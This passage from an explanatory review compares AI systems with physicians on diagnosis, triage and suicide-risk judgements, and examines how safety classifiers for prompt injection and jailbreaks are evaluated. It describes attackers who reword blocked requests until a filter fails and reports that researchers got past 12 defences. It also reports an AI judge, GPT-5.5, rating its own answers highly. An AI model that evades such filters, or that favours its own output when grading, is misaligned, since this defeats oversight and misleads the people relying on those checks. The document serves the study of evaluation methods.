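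Physicians answered the questions for 100 randomly chosen cases. Chief physicians, the most senior grade in Chinese hospitals, did best. The less senior attending physicians did slightly worse, and GPT-5 and o3 were the only models to outperform them, by a small margin. With 100 cases and an accuracy of around 36%, the margin of error is about nine percentage points, so the order of the top four is uncertain. o3 had also written the questions it was tested on. The physicians' checks could remove wrong questions, but not necessarily a bias towards the kind that o3 tends to answer correctly.

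LiveClin is good evidence that recent cases are harder for models than older cases, but it is a weak basis for comparing today's models with doctors. It tested models from 2024 and 2025, while other studies published in 2026 used newer ones, such as GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### Microsoft's diagnostic system

In October 2026, *Science* published a Microsoft study of MAI-DxO, a system that diagnoses patients step by step. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) reported that MAI-DxO was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, an earlier manuscript by Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), describes the method in detail.

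The team took 304 consecutive cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published between 2017 and 2025 as teaching material. The participant, human or AI, first sees only two or three sentences about the patient, and can then ask questions, order tests or give one final diagnosis. A separate language model has the full case and reveals a finding only when the participant asks for it.

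字母榜's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the study, describes the case of a patient who had been falling for months and had weak legs, bruises, bleeding gums and loose teeth. GPT-5 on its own ordered several tests for a nerve disorder and ended with a vague explanation that combined several causes. MAI-DxO connected the bleeding gums with an earlier stomach operation and a diet with little fruit, which suggested scurvy, and ordered a vitamin C test that confirmed it.

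Participants often order tests that the published case doesn't mention. At first the answer was "Not Available", but participants could tell from this that they were on the wrong track. Nori and colleagues therefore had the language model invent a result consistent with the rest of the case. Physicians reviewed 508 of its replies, flagged eight as possibly inappropriate, and decided that none gave away the diagnosis.

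MAI-DxO is a set of instructions that makes one language model play five doctors. One ranks the three most likely diagnoses, and another chooses tests that would distinguish between them. A third argues against the leading diagnosis, a fourth objects to expensive tests that would add little, and the last checks the others' work for inconsistencies. The instructions work with models from different companies. According to IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), the best results came with GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

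Another language model grades the final diagnosis against the published one on a scale from 1 to 5. A score of 4 or 5 counts as correct, meaning the answer names the right disease and any missing detail would hardly change the treatment. When Microsoft's own physicians regraded 112 diagnoses, they disagreed with the grading model on five.

字母榜 uses figures from the study's public manuscript to compare the system with GPT-5 alone and with doctors who could consult references. The costs are estimated US prices for the visits and tests.

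| | Accuracy on the 304 journal cases | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 78.9% | $8,409 |
| MAI-DxO | 83.2% | $5,430 |
| MAI-DxO with a spending limit | 80.9% | $2,241 |
| Physicians with references | 36.1% | $4,725 |

A fair comparison has to account for the cost of tests, because a participant who orders more of them has more information. MAI-DxO with a spending limit was more than twice as accurate as the physicians at less than half the cost, so its higher accuracy didn't come from ordering every test. Most of its accuracy came from the underlying model, since GPT-5 alone was only 4.3 points behind. The 2025 results also depended heavily on the model. Without MAI-DxO, GPT-4o solved 49.3% of the cases and the newer o3 solved 78.6%.

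The study also used 325 records from emergency departments, which are closer to everyday medicine. ICT&health's *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (2026) gives an accuracy of 80.3% for MAI-DxO and 46.8% for the physicians. The physicians did better than on the journal cases and the system's accuracy hardly changed, so its lead shrank from 47 points to 33.5.

### The newest 56 cases

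The journal cases are behind a paywall but could still have been in a model's training data. To guard against leakage, Nori and colleagues set aside the 56 newest cases, from 2024 and 2025, and didn't run any version of MAI-DxO on them until the design was final. The developers therefore couldn't adjust their instructions to these cases. Most were also published after the knowledge cutoffs of the models in the 2025 manuscript, so those models couldn't have been trained on them.

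MAI-DxO did about as well on the 56 newest cases as on the other 248, and AI systems in general tended to do slightly better on the newest ones. If the systems had memorised answers to the older cases, they would have done worse on the newest ones, unless those happened to be easier. But at an accuracy of about 80%, the margin of error for a difference between groups of 56 and 248 cases is roughly 12 points. Memory is therefore very unlikely to explain a lead of 60 points over doctors, but it could have raised the AI scores by a smaller amount.

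A case from May 2025 was new to o3 but may be in the training data of a model trained a year later, so fewer of the 56 cases will be usable for each new model unless researchers add more.

### The physicians' working conditions

For the 2025 manuscript, Microsoft recruited 21 physicians in the United States and Britain with a median of 12 years' experience. They worked only on the 56 newest cases and gave 764 diagnoses, of which 19.9% were correct. The best physician got 41% right. The physicians used the same text interface as the AI and had no time limit, but the researchers asked them to complete as many cases as possible. They spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each case, which is very little for cases that a medical journal chose for their difficulty.

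The doctors were also not allowed to use search engines, language models or any other online source. This rule was reasonable, because a doctor who searched for the symptoms might find the published article and its diagnosis. But it also deprived the doctors of sources they use at work.

EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that, in the version in *Science*, physicians scored 22% without references and 36% with textbooks and online sources. That 14-point difference is more than three times the gain from adding MAI-DxO to GPT-5, which shows how much rules on using references matter. The physicians worked alone, and being able to ask a colleague might have helped them further.

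### Generalists and specialists

Of the 21 physicians, 17 worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. None specialized in the diseases they had to diagnose. In practice, a generalist who suspects a rare cancer or an immune disorder refers the patient to a specialist. The comparison supports the claim that MAI-DxO is much better than a generalist working alone on unusually hard cases, but it isn't evidence that MAI-DxO matches specialists. The advantage over generalists could still matter a great deal in a remote clinic with no specialist to call.

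Nori and colleagues suggest that AI systems should perhaps compete with whole hospital teams, because no single doctor can know every field. Simply recruiting specialists for the same test wouldn't solve the problem, as a made-up example shows. Suppose the cases are spread evenly over ten fields, and each specialist solves 80% of the cases in their own field and 25% of the others. Over the whole set, a specialist would score:

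0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 25% = 30.5%

An AI system that solves 80% of cases in every field would beat each specialist by about 50 percentage points, but a hospital that sent every patient to the right specialist would also solve 80%. To test for parity with specialists, researchers would have to give each of them cases from their own field, or let a team work on each case together. The cost of referrals and the risk of sending a patient to the wrong specialist would then count toward the human result.

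The journal cases also include only those that somebody eventually diagnosed, usually with more time and more tests than the study's physicians had. They therefore can't show whether an AI system would diagnose a case that a good hospital could not.

### No healthy patients

Every patient in the 304 journal cases had a disease that explained the symptoms. Nori and colleagues state that none was healthy or had a harmless condition, so they couldn't measure false positives. The 83% is therefore closer to a sensitivity than to an overall accuracy, and specificity can't be calculated from these cases.

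This may favour a system that readily suggests rare diseases, since they are often the right answer in these cases. Among ordinary patients, such a system would lead to needless tests and frighten people. Suppose one patient in a hundred has a serious rare disease and the system detects 83% of them. If its specificity were 99%, 46% of its positive diagnoses would be correct. If it were 95%, only 14% would be. Both specificities are guesses, because the journal cases provide no information about specificity.

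The emergency records come from ordinary hospital visits, so they are a better guide to everyday use. But missing a heart attack and diagnosing one in a patient with indigestion each count as one wrong answer, so the 80.3% accuracy doesn't show how often each kind of error happens.

The final diagnosis is also only part of a doctor's reasoning. HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) describes a study by Arya Rao of Harvard Medical School and colleagues. The language models they tested were highly accurate on final diagnoses but worse at differential diagnosis, which means listing the conditions that could explain the symptoms. Doctors use that list to decide which dangerous diseases to rule out first. A benchmark that grades only the final diagnosis can miss this weakness.

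### Consultations by video

In a text-based test, someone has already turned the patient's symptoms into words. Video consultations are more realistic because the system has to see and hear the patient. A 2026 study by Shah and colleagues used 20 scenarios to compare primary care physicians with a system based on Google's Gemini models. The physicians did better in 72 of 140 comparisons, the AI did better in 19, and neither had the advantage in the other 49.

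In another Google study from the same year, *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations*, Nagda, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared a newer system, AMIE (Video), with ten primary care physicians and got a very different result. Fifteen professional actors played patients in 100 scenarios, and 20 other physicians rated the consultations. The researchers had used a separate set of 20 scenarios in a pilot study.

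AMIE (Video) divides the work between three programs. One talks to the patient, another keeps track of possible diagnoses and what to ask next, and a third monitors the video and audio for signs such as a cough. Because the second and third work in the background, the system replied within 2.6 seconds on average, compared with 21.4 seconds for the design used by Shah and colleagues. The two studies had different scenarios and measures, so the better result can't be credited to the new design alone.

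| | AMIE (Video) | Primary care physicians |
|---|---|---|
| First diagnosis correct | 91% | 77% |
| Correct diagnosis among the first three | 98% | 90% |
| Points on scenario checklists, overall | 83% | 68% |
| Points for observing and examining the patient | 74% | 47% |
| Length of conversation | 8.9 minutes | 9.3 minutes |

The difference in first diagnoses was statistically significant (p = 0.039), but the difference within the first three was not (p = 0.179). The physicians averaged 4.5 years' experience after training, and because there were only ten of them, another group could have scored noticeably higher or lower. Generalists were a suitable comparison here, unlike in the Microsoft study, because the scenarios covered complaints that people might bring to a primary care physician by video. "Expert-level" in the title therefore means the level of a primary care physician.

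The largest gap, in observing and examining the patient, is the hardest to interpret. AMIE (Video) earned points by guiding patients through physical examinations, such as moving a painful joint in front of the camera, while the physicians relied more on questions. Nagda and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how useful such examinations are over video. In these scenarios, a text-only version of AMIE, which couldn't see the patient, lost many of these points but was about as accurate in its diagnoses.

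Using actors also limits what a study can test. In automated tests on short recordings, AMIE scored only 3% on nystagmus (involuntary eye movements) and 24% on tremors. Actors can hardly fake most involuntary eye movements, so the consultations probably tested the system's worst weaknesses less than real patients would. The study also excluded children, hospital inpatients and skin conditions. Even with conditions that actors could perform, AMIE sometimes missed things, such as a patient moving the wrong knee.

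Unlike the journal cases, the scenarios included some patients whose complaint had already gone away and who had no disease. Nagda and colleagues pooled these patients with the rest in their main accuracy figures, so the 91% is neither a sensitivity nor a specificity. Separate figures for the two groups would show whether the system diagnoses disease in people who have none.

### From simulated cases to patients

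Studies with real patients and their records have begun. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) describes a study by researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a hospital in Boston. In one case, a patient with a blood clot in the lungs was getting worse. The medical team suspected that the medication wasn't working, while the model found a history of lupus in the records and correctly suggested lupus as the cause. Hospital records are much less likely than published cases to be in a model's training data, but somebody still has to examine the patient and write the records.

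In a feasibility study at the same hospital, 98 patients discussed their symptoms with AMIE by text before seeing a doctor, according to 字母榜. A physician watched every conversation live, which protected the patients but meant the study didn't test AMIE working alone.

Microsoft also plans a study there. EconoTimes reports that patients will talk to MAI-DxO and that researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent ones. A hospital's ordinary patients include people with nothing seriously wrong, so such a study could measure false alarms, which the journal cases leave out. To do this, the researchers would have to follow up the patients the system classifies as healthy.

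## What the same standards ask of AI judgements about safety

Researchers also compare AI with professionals on judgements about safety. An emergency department has to decide which patients can't wait, and a crisis service has to recognise callers at risk of suicide. Companies that run chatbots have to detect requests for help with crimes and check whether the chatbot's answers could hurt someone. In each task a program classifies a text, so sensitivity and specificity apply as they do to a scan. The dangerous cases count as positive, and missing one is usually more harmful than a false alarm.

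### What takes the place of the patient

A patient-wise split keeps together records that share clues to the diagnosis. Texts can share clues in several ways, and each way requires its own split.

| What the texts share | Clue to the answer | What to keep on one side of the split |
|---|---|---|
| A conversation | Later messages return to the same events | All messages from the conversation |
| A user | Writing style and circumstances | All of the user's conversations |
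| A family of reworded prompts | The same opening or template | The whole family |
| A source dataset | Format and typical subjects | The whole dataset |
| The model that wrote them | Favourite phrases, length and layout | All texts by that model |

The right way to split the data depends on the intended use, as in medicine. A filter that will face new kinds of attack should be tested on kinds of attack that were not in its training data. In *Large language model performance versus human expert ratings* (2025), Thomas, Elyoseph and colleagues used complete chat histories from a German crisis service for young people, one of which covered 361 counselling sessions. A classifier trained on a random split of single sessions from such a collection could learn to recognise the person.

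A classifier can get a perfect score when reworded versions of the same prompt appear in both the training and test sets. *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) describes a classifier for prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker plants in a text for a language model to follow. The classifier was 100% accurate on a random 10% of the prompts held back for testing, but 70.1% of those had the same first 50 characters as a training prompt. When the researchers withheld three types of attack from training and tested mostly on those, accuracy was 75.5%.

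The second test removes close copies and also introduces unfamiliar attacks, so the gap of almost 25 points has two possible causes. A third test could separate these causes by keeping each family together while leaving every attack type in the training data. The 75.5% is the better guide to how the classifier will handle attacks nobody has thought of yet.

### Leaving out one dataset at a time

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) compared random cross-validation with testing on a whole dataset left out of training. It used 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts included plain requests for harmful help, prompt injections, and jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around a model's safety training. The classifier was a logistic regression on a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally while processing a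 prompt. Fomin merged two similar datasets, which left 17 rounds of testing.

| Source of the activations | AUC, random five-fold cross-validation | AUC, leaving out one dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Some of the datasets came with an official test set, but using those didn't help. The AUC for Llama was 0.997, because the test prompts still came from the same sources as the training prompts.

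Six of the datasets contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so a classifier could label those prompts correctly just by recognising the dataset. A classifier trained to identify the dataset from Llama's activations was right 89% of the time. The ECG networks could have used the same shortcut, since a recording's source helped to predict its diagnosis. Recognising the dataset can't fully explain the fall in accuracy, though, because in five datasets containing both kinds of prompt, accuracy still fell by 12.5 percentage points when Fomin left the dataset out of training.

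Part of the fall in AUC may come from pooling scores across rounds. Each round trains a new classifier, and the best threshold varied widely between rounds, so a score of 0.7 can mean different things in each. A company would have a similar problem if it set a threshold on old data and applied it to new traffic.

On ordinary Enron emails, the classifier's false-alarm rate was 0.8% when the training data included other Enron emails and 17.4% when it didn't. Leaving another dataset out of training lowered accuracy only from 97.9% to 96.7%. The classifier detected 98.9% of the attacks in the InjecAgent dataset when it used Llama's activations, but none when it used those of the smaller Qwen model. Fomin tried seven standard remedies, and none came close to closing the gap.

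### Emergency triage

Triage means sorting patients by urgency. *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* (Wong and Wong, 2026) reports a test of a program called MECR-RAG at a Hong Kong hospital. The program takes the nurse's notes on a new arrival, looks up relevant triage guidelines and similar past cases, and passes everything to the language model DeepSeek-V3, which assigns one of five urgency categories. The test set had 236 patients from 12 randomly chosen days in 2023.

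Wong and Wong used two reference standards. The first was the opinion of two nurses with more than ten years' emergency experience, who read only the notes made on arrival. A third senior nurse settled disagreements. MECR-RAG chose the same category as this panel for 80.2% of the patients, compared with 54.2% for DeepSeek-V3 without the guidelines and past cases. The published confidence interval for the 80.2% is 79.5% to 80.8%. With 236 patients, the margin of error should be about five percentage points, so the interval probably covers only the variation between repeated runs of the program.

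The second standard was what happened to the patients afterwards. Of the 226 with follow-up, 130 had a severe course.

| | Nurses on arrival | MECR-RAG |
|---|---|---|
| Severe cases rated urgent | 117 of 130 (90.0%) | 124 of 130 (95.4%) |
| Severe cases missed | 13 | 6 |
| Specificity | 81% | 80% |
| Weighted harm per 100 patients | 19.5 | 13.7 |

The index in the last row weights different errors differently. Specificity was almost equal, so a lower threshold for flagging patients can't explain the program's higher sensitivity. The difference in sensitivity comes from seven patients. McNemar's exact test gives the published p-value of 0.02 if the program detected seven patients the nurses missed and didn't miss any the nurses detected.

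This is better evidence than agreement with a panel, but it doesn't show that a program could replace the nurses, who had examined the patients and written the notes that the program used. The outcome may also depend partly on the nurse's decision, whereas a biopsy result doesn't depend on the dermatologist's guess. A patient who waits too long because of a low rating can get worse. That would count as a miss for the nurse, and the program would get credit for a high rating that nobody acted on.

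The 3,000 past cases came from 2024 and the test patients from 2023, but someone who often visits the emergency department could be in both sets. A strict test would remove all of a test patient's other visits before the program looks for similar cases.

Other triage studies use only clinicians' ratings as the standard. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* tested seven language models on 39,375 patients from a hospital in Thessaloniki, and the best model chose the physician's urgency level in 61.7% of cases. *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* (Aygun, Imdat and Dalgic, 2026) used paediatric specialists' ratings as the standard. Those ratings matched ChatGPT 4o's in 76.1% of cases, nurses' in 53.1% and Grok 3's in 47.0%. A dangerous delay and a needless rush count as the same error in these percentages.

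### Suicide risk

*Large Language Models Versus Expert Clinicians in Crisis Prediction* (Lee, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4, which is now several generations old, with three psychiatrists and three psychologists. They all read texts of about 50 words that patients of an online mental health service had written on joining, and predicted which patients would report suicidal thoughts with a specific plan. The sample had 140 patients who reported such a plan when they joined and 200 who never reported suicidal thoughts.

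| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Missed, of 140 | False alarms, of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 62% | 71% | about 53 | about 58 |
| Clinicians, on average | 53% | 82% | about 66 | about 36 |
| GPT-4, told of past attempts | 84% | 51% | about 22 | about 98 |
| Clinicians, told of past attempts | 59% | 86% | about 57 | about 28 |
| Past attempt alone | 39% | 93% | 85 | 14 |

GPT-4 identified more of the patients with a plan than the clinicians did, but it also raised more false alarms. The binormal measure d, which adjusts for differences in threshold, was 0.86 for GPT-4 and 0.99 for the clinicians. With information about past attempts, it rose to 1.02 and 1.31. The clinicians therefore separated the two groups better, and GPT-4's higher sensitivity is consistent with a lower threshold for flagging patients. Averaging the six clinicians' rates also slightly understates their skill.

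The abstract gives GPT-4's sensitivity with past attempts as 59% instead of 84%. Only 84% fits the published precision of 0.54, so the abstract is probably wrong.

The bottom row of the table classifies patients by a single yes-or-no question about past attempts, which is the equivalent of asking people with a cough whether they have symptoms. This gives an accuracy of 71%. GPT-4's accuracy was 67% when it was given only the text and 64% when it was also given the answer to that question. The clinicians, who had both the text and the answer, reached 75%.

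The test was easier than clinical practice because it left out patients who had suicidal thoughts but no plan, but harder because readers could not talk to the patient, as a clinician normally would. The reference standard was the patient's own answer to a questionnaire, so the study measured how well readers predict what people will report, and some people may not report a plan they have.

### Judgements without a tissue diagnosis

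Many safety judgements have no reference test, like a biopsy, to check them against. Thomas and colleagues had four trained raters look for 16 suicide risk factors in each chat history. They counted a factor as present if more than half the raters found it, so a two-two tie counted as absent. A cautious crisis service might count ties as present, and the same program would then have a different sensitivity.

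*Safety and accuracy of digitally supported primary and secondary urgent care*, a study of telephone triage in England, used the urgency level that patients later received in the emergency department as a measure of clinical need. According to the study, this level is "not an absolute measure of the clinical needs of the patient", because it also depends on who assigned it and where.

Written authorities can also be wrong. In *Position*, which argues for judging medical AI by what happens to patients, Kaul and Khurshid (2026) describe a woman whose pancreatitis cleared up after she took ivacaftor, a cystic fibrosis drug. They gave Google's Gemini the official drug label and asked it to check an answer that called the drug ineffective for her. Gemini approved the answer, because labels don't cover unapproved uses. When they attached the published case report, it chose the correct answer.

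Kaul and Khurshid's main example is a language model that grades other models' answers. HealthBench, a set of health questions and conversations for testing language models, uses OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to check answers against criteria that clinicians wrote. The HealthBench paper concluded that GPT-4.1 agrees with clinicians about as well as clinicians agree with each other. Kaul and Khurshid looked at the 5,105 answers that GPT-4.1 and two clinicians had all checked for factual accuracy, where "yes" means that the answer contains no factual error.

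| | GPT-4.1: yes, accurate | GPT-4.1: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both clinicians: yes, accurate | 3,175 | 221 | 3,396 |
| Clinicians disagreed | 1,050 | 208 | 1,258 |
| Both clinicians: no | 246 | 205 | 451 |

GPT-4.1 agreed in 93% of cases where both clinicians found the answer accurate, but in only 45% of cases where both found an error. With an inaccurate answer as the positive case, its specificity was 93% and its sensitivity was 45%, so it accepted more than half of the answers that both clinicians had rejected.

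The overall agreement rate doesn't show this because most answers were accurate. On the 3,847 answers where the clinicians agreed with each other, GPT-4.1 matched their verdict 87.9% of the time, slightly less than the 88.3% that a program would have reached by approving every answer.

The clinicians weren't good at finding the same errors either. The table allows a comparison of GPT-4.1 and one clinician on equal terms, using the other clinician's verdict as the standard for both.

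| | Other clinician | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict overall | 75% | 79% |
| Same verdict when the first clinician found an error | 42% | 29% |
| Same verdict when the first clinician found none | 84% | 92% |

The claim of clinician-level agreement is true, but GPT-4.1 was still worse than the clinicians at catching errors. It rejected 12% of the answers, while the clinicians rejected 21%. Their skill as measured by d was about equal (0.83 for GPT-4.1 and 0.80 for a clinician), which suggests that GPT-4.1 was mainly too lenient. Leniency lowers overall agreement only slightly when errors are rare, but a grader meant to stop unsafe answers needs a lower threshold for rejecting them.

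None of these figures shows how often GPT-4.1 or the clinicians were right. Kaul and Khurshid calculate that the same verdicts could arise if GPT-4.1 were 66.2% accurate and the clinicians 87.6%, or if GPT-4.1 were 100% accurate and the clinicians 78.5%. To measure their accuracy, somebody would have to check the disputed answers against better evidence.

### AI judges compared with experts

Some studies report that an AI judge matches the experts' consensus more often than the experts match each other. *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots in simulated conversations about suicide, self-harm, domestic violence and substance misuse. Its judge, GPT-4o, matched the clinicians' consensus on 94.2% of items, while pairs of clinicians agreed on 89.4%. Vowels and colleagues conclude that the judge was more consistent than the clinicians.

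These two percentages measure different things. A consensus of several people contains fewer chance errors than one person's rating, so it is easier to match. Suppose three clinicians each rate 94.4% of yes-or-no items correctly and make their mistakes independently. Any two of them will agree on 89.4% of items, but a fourth clinician with the same skill will match the majority on 93.6%, close to GPT-4o's result. A fair comparison is between how often the judge matches the consensus and how often a clinician who had no part in it does.

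The 94.2% also covers all 151 rated conversations, including those the team used to adjust the judge's instructions. The team set some conversations aside for validation, and a separate result on those would be a better estimate. Agreement was lowest on how severe a suicide risk was (77.5% for the judge and 65.7% between clinicians). Across all four kinds of risk, most disagreements were between neighbouring levels such as "high" and "imminent", a distinction that can determine whether someone calls an ambulance.

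GPT-4o both played the patients in the benchmark and judged the replies. Vowels and colleagues checked that the simulated patients sounded like real users, but nobody in their real conversations was at risk, so the check doesn't cover conversations with at-risk users, which matter most.

*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) reports the judges' sensitivity separately. Measured against the clinicians' consensus, judges based on different models detected between 77.4% and 84.9% of the ratings of "High Potential for Harm", so even the best judge missed about one in seven. The judges also overestimated harm. In the most common disagreement between GPT-4o and a clinician, GPT-4o rated a reply as potentially very harmful and the clinician rated it as best practice.

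Two studies from 2026 tested AI judges on clinical answers in general. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026) trained a judge called PrecepTron on physicians' scores. They split the data by case, so the judge couldn't learn the right answer from other scored answers about the same patient.

However, they calculated most of their confidence intervals by resampling single answers instead of whole cases, which probably makes the intervals too narrow. For one task, they had fewer than ten cases and trained on 93 scored answers from two of them. Agreement with the physicians rose from 46% to 61%, but the test covers only a handful of cases.

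PrecepTron's results on emergency cases also show why one measure of agreement isn't enough. Training raised the share of scores close to the physicians' but lowered kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, from 0.68 to 0.60.

In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) used ready-made models as judges, so they had no training data to separate from test data. They excluded follow-up questions from longer conversations and resampled by question, which keeps all ratings of a question together. The 149 physicians compared pairs of answers from four systems on questions from their own specialties.

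The AI judges mostly agreed with the physicians about the best system but not about the order of the rest. GPT-5.5 rated its own answers highly, although the physicians had placed them last. Its rankings had an average correlation of −0.20 with the physicians' rankings, compared with 0.27 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.47 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. With only four systems to rank, these correlations are rough. Combining the three judges didn't help (−0.07). Buckley and colleagues found no systematic self-preference in slightly different models on other tasks, so developers have to check for it for each model and task.

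### When real cases are rare

Perhaps four in ten cases in a reader study are positive, whereas a chatbot company may have one dangerous conversation in a thousand, or fewer. The table applies several pairs of error rates to 100,000 conversations, 100 of them dangerous. The journal figures come from *Evaluating Generative Pretrained Transformer (GPT) models for suicide risk assessment*, which tested models on made-up diary entries.

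| Sensitivity and specificity | Found | Missed | False alarms | Alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% and 95% | 95 | 5 | 4,995 | 1.9% |
| 94% and 91% (GPT models, journals) | 94 | 6 | 8,991 | 1.0% |
| 62% and 71% (GPT-4, Lee and colleagues) | 62 | 38 | 28,971 | 0.2% |
| 53% and 82% (clinicians, same study) | 53 | 47 | 17,982 | 0.3% |
| 95% and 99.9% | 95 | 5 | 100 | 49% |

At this prevalence, a test that is right 95% of the time, both for people at risk and for people who aren't, would give fewer than one true alarm in 50. The clinicians would do no better, so matching them isn't enough for a program that screens everybody. Clinicians normally see people who have already asked for help, among whom risk is much more common.

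In the example, specificity has to reach 99.9% for about half of the alarms to be true, and most comparisons with professionals include too few cases to measure that. If a program raises no false alarms on 200 harmless cases, its actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as 1.5%. At that rate and 95% sensitivity, only 6% of alarms in the example would be true.

A second check can reduce false alarms. If another test with 95% sensitivity and specificity reviews every alarm and makes independent errors, 26% of the remaining alarms are true, but about ten dangerous conversations are missed instead of five. Two programs that read the same text may well misclassify the same ambiguous sentence, which would make the second check less useful than this calculation suggests.

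Whether 4,995 false alarms are too many depends on what follows an alarm. Acting on every alarm in the first row is worthwhile if helping one person in danger outweighs the harm of about 53 false alarms. Showing a helpline number probably meets that condition, but sending the police to someone's home might not.

False alarms can do harm even when the response looks cautious. For *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, Judd (2025) recruited 43 therapists and trainees to assess a chatbot's replies, and warns that a chatbot that withdraws from the conversation when a user mentions suicide may leave them feeling abandoned and discourage them from seeking help. The English study of telephone triage found that human call handlers had poor specificity, which may add to the pressure on emergency services.

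Fomin's comparison shows the same trade-off for prompt filters. PromptGuard 2, a filter already on the market, raised false alarms on 0.4% of harmless prompts and caught 37% of the attacks hidden in other material. Fomin's own classifier, at a strict threshold, raised false alarms on 3.7% of harmless prompts and caught 53% of those attacks. If one prompt in a thousand were an attack, about 9% of PromptGuard 2's alarms would be correct, compared with 1.4% for Fomin's classifier.

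The wording of a judge's instructions can move the threshold too. Fomin gave a language model four versions of the instructions for spotting hidden attacks. Detection ranged from 11% with 1.4% false alarms to 93% with 18.9% false alarms. A parity claim about such a judge applies only to the exact wording tested.

### People who adapt to the classifier

Unlike a tumour, a person whose request is blocked by a safety filter can reword it and try again. If a filter catches 95% of attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 14 times has a better than even chance of getting through at least once. Attackers who learn from each refusal should need fewer attempts. But someone who first gets through on the 14th attempt has already been blocked 13 times, which a company can detect if it counts blocked requests per user. It should therefore measure sensitivity per user as well as per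 prompt.

Fomin points out that leaving out whole datasets tests how a classifier copes with unfamiliar data, and that those data stay the same whatever the classifier does. The method therefore doesn't measure how well a classifier withstands people who adapt their attacks to it. Fomin cites work from 2025 in which researchers did this to 12 recent defences and got past them. Unlike a reader study, a safety test needs people who try to defeat the classifier, with a stated amount of time and knowledge of how it works.

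Developers adapt too, if they can see the test, so Vowels and colleagues keep the patients' instructions, the scoring examples and the conversations secret.

People in danger may also hide it. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, judges and clinicians agreed more when the simulated user disclosed a lot than when the user disclosed little. A test set made up mostly of explicit statements would overestimate how well a program detects people who only hint at their plans.

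### Choosing the human baseline

Buckley and colleagues list questions that researchers should settle before calling a group of people the human baseline. Should the comparison use average physicians or experts, and generalists or specialists? Would the results differ if the physicians came from another region, had more years in practice or worked outside university hospitals? How reliable are the physicians' ratings?

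Feng and colleagues recommend matching experts to the subject of each question. In their study, the specialised tool OpenEvidence beat three general-purpose models, while an earlier study with 12 reviewers from one institution had found the reverse. The questions and scoring methods also differed, so the choice of reviewers is only one possible reason for the conflicting results. Their own panel also has a weakness, because OpenEvidence sent the invitations and only 149 of the 12,000 physicians it contacted completed the survey.

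Training the experts also affects the baseline. Before the main study, the clinicians in K-Bench practised on five conversations and discussed their ratings with the researchers. Raters trained this way will agree more often than colleagues who have never discussed the rules. A program that received the same detailed rules should be compared with trained raters, but a claim about ordinary practice requires a comparison with people working as they usually do.

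For triage, the natural baseline is the nurse who would otherwise make the decision, seeing the same patient under the same time pressure. A baseline for harmful requests is harder to choose, because no profession has the authority to settle which requests a chatbot should refuse. Each company writes its own policy, and two companies can label the same question about poisons differently without either making a factual mistake. A fair baseline would be trained moderators who apply the same written policy to the same conversations. A high score would then mean that the program applies the policy as well as they do, but it wouldn't show whether the policy prevents harm.
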